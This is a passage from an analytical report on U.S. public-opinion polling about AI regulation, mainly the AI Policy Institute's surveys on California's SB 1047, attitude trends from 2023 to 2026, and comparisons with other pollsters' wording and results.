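The fuller arguments against the bill included the claims that AI laws should focus on current harms and that the federal government, not California, should deal with long-term risks. For the last question in the table, Colson and Ball listed supporters such as Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Los Angeles Times. The opponents they listed included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many AI startups and investors.

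The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15, which suggests that a well-funded campaign against the bill could have won over some of its supporters. Much of the effect of the names seems to have come from Democrats, whose support fell from 61% on the fuller arguments to 50% when they saw who was on each side. Republican support barely moved, from 46% to 47%. Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats, and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, so some Democrats may have been following their party.

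But the three questions measured different things. People can support a bill while finding its critics' arguments better, or side with the critics because they like them. Question order also matters, and AIPI's release does not mention varying it. If everyone saw the questions in the same order, many would have tried to stay consistent with their first answer, hiding some of the effect of the arguments. Respondents had also read two versions of the case against the bill by the time they saw the names, so the names may not explain all of the last drop. Showing each version to a different, randomly chosen group would have separated these effects.

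Two other results from the poll show how answers depend on the alternative offered. Voters were more worried about bad actors using AI than about power concentrating in Big Tech, by 54% to 31%. In addition, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Bold Decision had found that voters preferred federal policy by 51% to 25%, but its question didn't address what should happen if Congress failed to act. Many voters may prefer a federal law and still want a state law in the meantime.

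### The case that AIPI led its respondents

Critics of AIPI's question wording can make a good case from its own results. In July, 57% agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 16% with the opponents'. After Ball helped write the arguments, the split was 54% to 28%. The 12-point rise in the opponents' share is larger than sampling error would plausibly explain. Two more months of public debate, including Pelosi's opposition, may explain some of it. But when AIPI retested the fear-mongering argument in early August, 16% again agreed with opponents, so the better arguments probably account for much of the increase.

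The insulting phrase was not the only problem with AIPI's wording. Its questions usually set a vivid danger, such as a biological weapon, against an abstract drawback, such as red tape. They also described rules by what they were meant to prevent, so voters judged a safety test on the assumption that it would work. Brookings (2024) noted that misrepresentations of the bill's text had influenced even the legislature's final amendment, so voters could not reasonably be expected to correct a pollster's summary.

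AIPI's best reply is the joint poll on SB 1047, where a critic helped choose the words and most voters still supported the bill. AIPI has since tried to answer the objection more generally with a June 2026 poll that asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Between 59% and 78% were in favor, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least 5 to 2 each time. The questions varied the policy and the format, but AIPI wrote all eight, so they can't show what a skeptic's wording would have produced. The joint poll is better evidence of that, and it suggests that AIPI's July questions, which had the bill ahead by 3 to 1 or more, exaggerated its lead, and that a fairer estimate is between about 1.5 and 2.5 to 1. Bold Decision got the opposite result only by leaving out the case for the bill and misdescribing whom it covered.

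The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, two weeks after the joint poll. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", according to his veto message, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The polls offered little guidance on that objection, because their main questions had asked whether voters supported the bill, not whether they would rather regulate the largest models or the riskiest uses. In a statement released by Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of the co-sponsor Economic Security California Action said that the "vast majority of Californians" wanted their leaders to prioritize AI safety. Ball, in a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces and seeking agreement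 on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency.

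## Answers to repeated questions from 2023 to 2026, and what other pollsters found

AIPI has asked some questions more than once, so its polls can help show whether Americans have grown more or less wary of AI. Several answers changed by more than chance would explain, though not all in the same direction. AIPI also changed its panels, weighting and some of its wording over the same period.

### Six answers over three years

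One of these polls, which 1,053 people answered on May 3, is almost certainly from 2024, though its toplines omit the year. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described its July 2023 poll as its first, which rules out May 2023. In the May 3 poll, AIPI told respondents that the Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips "last year", and the administration had tightened those restrictions in October 2023. AIPI also asked about a bill to stop exports of powerful AI models. House members introduced a bill to control such exports on May 8, 2024, according to the law firm Fenwick's note *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024).

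| Answer | 2023 | May 3 (probably 2024) | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 62% (July) | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 21% (July) | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| It would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly | 62% (July) | 50% | – | – |
| Tech executives can't be trusted to self-regulate | 82% (July) | 73% | – | – |
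| Against open-sourcing powerful models | 47% (September) | 56% | – | – |
| Make it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries | – | 64% | 63% | – |

The July 2023 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points and the May 3 poll 4.9, so a change between them has a margin of √(3.3² + 4.9²), or about 5.9 points. Chance could explain the 4-point fall in concern, but probably not the 12-point fall in support for stopping or slowing AI or the 9-point fall in distrust of executives. The same calculation gives a margin of 6.0 points for the next interval, when concern fell by 8, and 5.5 for the last, when it rose by 6. That last rise is too close to the margin to mean much, since AIPI rounds its percentages.

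Even a significant difference may reflect a change in the poll rather than in public opinion. AIPI used YouGov's panel in July 2023 and other web panels later. Between July and May 3, the shares who were concerned and excited both fell by 4 points, while the neutral share rose from 16% to 26%. If people had been warming to AI, excitement should have risen. The share who trusted executives barely changed, from 13% to 14%, and most of the drop in distrust was matched by a rise in "not sure". A panel with more people who lack firm views, or who aren't reading closely, would produce this pattern. The change on the slowing question is more likely to reflect a real shift in opinion, because disagreement rose from 26% to 33%.

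A sample's age mix also affects the result. In June 2026, concern ranged from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, so shifting a tenth of a sample from the youngest group to the oldest would raise overall concern by about 3 points.

AIPI weighted the January 2025 sample by age but not the May 3 one, which could explain part of the drop in concern between them. In June 2026 it polled likely voters, who tend to be older than adults in general. It also changed the question to ask about concern over "the risks" and added a "not sure" option, which 6% chose.

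Two polls from early 2026 show how much the choice of sample can matter. In January, 65% of voters in ten toss-up House districts were more concerned than excited about AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026). Weeks later, the institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported a figure of 55% in eight states with competitive Senate races. The margins of error were 2.4 and 2.1 points, so chance can't explain the 10-point gap, and national opinion rarely moves that fast. The gap probably came mostly from differences in who was polled and where. A 12-point fall in concern between July 2023 and January 2025 could have a similar cause, since those polls used different kinds of panel.

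Party politics may also have played a part, since people may worry less about AI when their own party is in charge of it. On May 3, 73% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office, 53% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats were. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, by 61% to 52%. The May 3 poll may also have reached unusually cautious Republicans, since 76% of them wanted to stop or significantly slow AI, compared with 43% of Democrats.

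Answers on specific policies don't show a general retreat from caution. Opposition to open-sourcing powerful models rose by 9 points between September 2023 and May 3. AIPI repeated its long export question word for word in January 2025, and support hardly changed. TIME had also reported 63% support in late June 2024. Throughout the series, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by at least two to one.

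AIPI worded its liability questions slightly differently each time, but support stayed near 70%. In the House districts, 68% would hold companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as mass-casualty attacks, and 15% would not. That question included the objection that such a rule would punish developers for other people's misuse. In the same poll, 58% backed a bill to reduce liability for companies that voluntarily test their models for dangerous abilities. The two positions are compatible, but the poll doesn't show how much legal protection voters would trade for testing.

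### Mandates, a temporary ban or no regulation

AIPI's January 2025 poll, which it conducted for the news outlet Transformer, compared three approaches to AI two at a time:

- **No regulation:** users would be responsible for illegal uses of AI, and the companies making the models would face no additional rules.
- **Safety mandates:** as in AIPI's June 2024 poll, a government board would have to certify advanced models before release.
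- **Ban:** building systems larger than any in existence would be illegal until more research proved that they would be safe.

AIPI repeated the comparisons in 2026 with revised descriptions.

| Choice | January 2025 | January 2026 (ten House districts) | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates over no regulation | 73% to 7% | 81% to 8% | 78% to 8% |
| Mandates over a ban | 58% to 20% | 64% to 22% | 66% to 21% |
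| A ban over no regulation | 48% to 18% | 62% to 20% | 63% to 17% |

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* summed up the last pairing by saying the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. That overstated the proposal, which would have allowed existing systems, and larger ones once research had shown them to be safe.

The pairings show that wanting slower AI is different from wanting a ban. Only 20% chose a ban over mandates in January 2025, so a ban was not the first choice of most of the 48% who chose it over no regulation. Mandates could also slow AI, since companies would have to wait for the board's approval, so a voter could want slower progress and still reject a ban. The AI Policy Institute drew a similar conclusion from its June 2026 results, interpreting support for the ban as opposition to leaving AI unregulated.

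However, the 78% to 8% result came from comparing regulation with a "no regulation" option that made users responsible for all illegal activity, which could leave developers with less liability than existing law does. AIPI offered more realistic alternatives in two other June 2026 questions, which are a better guide to support for binding rules, and the majorities were smaller. Voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

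The 2026 descriptions also differed from the originals in ways that could have raised support for the mandates and the ban. AIPI renamed the mandates "regulatory guardrails" and removed the government board, so the description required safety measures without saying who would enforce them. In its list of extreme risks, AIPI replaced cyberattacks with AI evading human control. The ban now covered "more powerful" systems instead of "larger" ones, and the new wording is easier to understand.

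Support for a ban over no regulation rose 15 points between January 2025 and June 2026, while support for no regulation fell only 1. Nearly all of the change came from people who had previously been unsure. The clearer wording may have helped them decide, and AIPI's switch to likely voters and its lower weighting of people who failed attention checks may also have contributed. Some people may have become more worried about AI. But when the choice was between a ban and mandates, the lead for mandates grew from 38 points to 45.

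In another question in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. That proposal resembles the ban but would take effect at a higher level of capability. Respondents had only to agree or disagree, with no competing policy or mention of drawbacks. When AIPI offered guardrails as an alternative to the ban, 21% chose the ban. Public First found that banning new AI research was one of only three policies it tested that more Americans considered a bad idea than a good one.

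Answers about local data centers followed a similar pattern in June 2026. Voters preferred a ban to allowing the centers without AI rules, by 57% to 21%, but preferred allowing them with guardrails to a ban, by 47% to 38%. Those guardrails could include retraining for workers, so some of that support may have come from people worried about jobs.

### Elon Musk and other famous names

In a poll from around the start of Trump's second term, the AI Policy Institute reported that voters backed Elon Musk's approach to AI by 62% to 11%. The institute described that approach as building AI infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks, and contrasted it with venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's hands-off approach.

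Musk's name makes the result harder to interpret. In January 2025, 52% of adults viewed Musk unfavorably and 36% favorably, according to New America's *AP/NORC DOGE Poll* (2025). By June, 57% had an unfavorable view, and AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found a wide party divide. If AIPI showed respondents the names, the result reflects opinions of the two men as well as their policies. If it didn't, the result is evidence of support for the policy but reveals little about opinions of Musk. In either case, 62% is far more than the share who liked Musk, so much of the support must have come from the description, which was easy to support because it promised both progress and safety.

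The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a cleaner test, in which voters saw statements about AI from public figures in random order and without the speakers' names. Voters agreed least with Andreessen's and most with Pope Leo XIV's. Andreessen's position therefore seems unpopular even without his name attached, which supports the direction of AIPI's result.

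Trump's name may have had a larger effect in late 2026, when AIPI asked about a voluntary accord on superintelligence that the president had signed with six AI companies. Support was 88% among Republicans and 60% among Democrats, a gap of 28 points. In June, the widest party gap on the policies AIPI highlighted was 11 points, on export controls. AIPI found that AI policy barely divides the parties, but that may change once voters associate a proposal with a president.

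### Polls that offer a middle option

Other pollsters also find that few Americans want AI to move faster, but the share who want it to slow down depends heavily on the answers offered. The May 3 poll offered only "faster" and "slower". Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported on a similar choice between developing AI slowly to get it right and developing it quickly despite mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described a Fox News poll that offered a choice between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

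Three polls that offered a middle option produced lower figures. AI Impacts lists one from Public First in 2023, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports another from the Sentience Institute that year. In the third, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI in March 2026.

| Poll | Slower, or too fast | Same pace, or about right | Faster, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
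| AIPI, May 3 | 83% | Not offered | 17% |
| Axios, 2025 | 77% | Not offered | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | Not offered | About 20% |
| Public First, 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% |

AIPI's 83% therefore probably includes many people who were content with the current pace. The wording also matters, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. Public First asked what should happen, while the Sentience Institute and Blue Rose asked how people felt about the pace.

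The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 8 points higher in Blue Rose's 2026 poll than in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey. Unease about the pace may have grown, but differences between the two pollsters could also explain the gap.

Answers about general attitudes toward AI also depend on the options offered. In summer 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. A few weeks earlier, AIPI had offered a "totally neutral" option instead and found 62% concerned and 21% excited.

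AIPI's questions about state laws are another example. In the House districts, 33% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. In the national June 2026 poll, AIPI added the option of letting states regulate until Congress passed a law. Half chose it, and only 16% opposed any state regulation. AIPI combined that half with the 20% who wanted states to set their own rules and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But combining it with the 16% would give 66% who might accept federal law replacing state rules.

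Competition with China can also change people's answers. Fox News found a large majority for caution even though the other option it offered mentioned China. Public First stated the drawback of caution more explicitly, asking whether the United States should put responsible development first even if other countries took the lead. 35% said yes, while 43% preferred to stay at the frontier. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also suggests that support for going slowly may depend on whether people expect rivals to catch up.

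The University of Maryland's surveys are the best outside check on support for regulation, because respondents get a briefing and arguments on both sides before they decide. In *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 74% supported a new federal agency for AI, compared with 56% in AIPI's July 2023 poll. In AIPI's poll, 30% were unsure, and a briefing may help such people decide.

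*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, found that many were persuaded by the argument about harm to innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74% between the two surveys. These results make it hard to argue that people support regulation only because AIPI leaves out opposing arguments. They are less useful as a check on AIPI's samples, because Maryland also drew on Cint's panels. They also provide little evidence about slowing AI, since many of the proposals concerned deepfakes and automated decisions.

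### How much AI matters to voters

Many voters support regulating AI, but it has not been a priority for most of them. On May 3, 74% of respondents told AIPI that regulating AI was at least somewhat important, though they didn't have to weigh it against other issues such as the economy or health care. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% named AI.

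The share is higher now but still small. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher. Some may have answered the extinction question without much conviction, while others may doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk.

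A week later, 74% of voters in AIPI's June 2026 poll said they expected AI to become a more important political issue, and 15% expected it to become less important.
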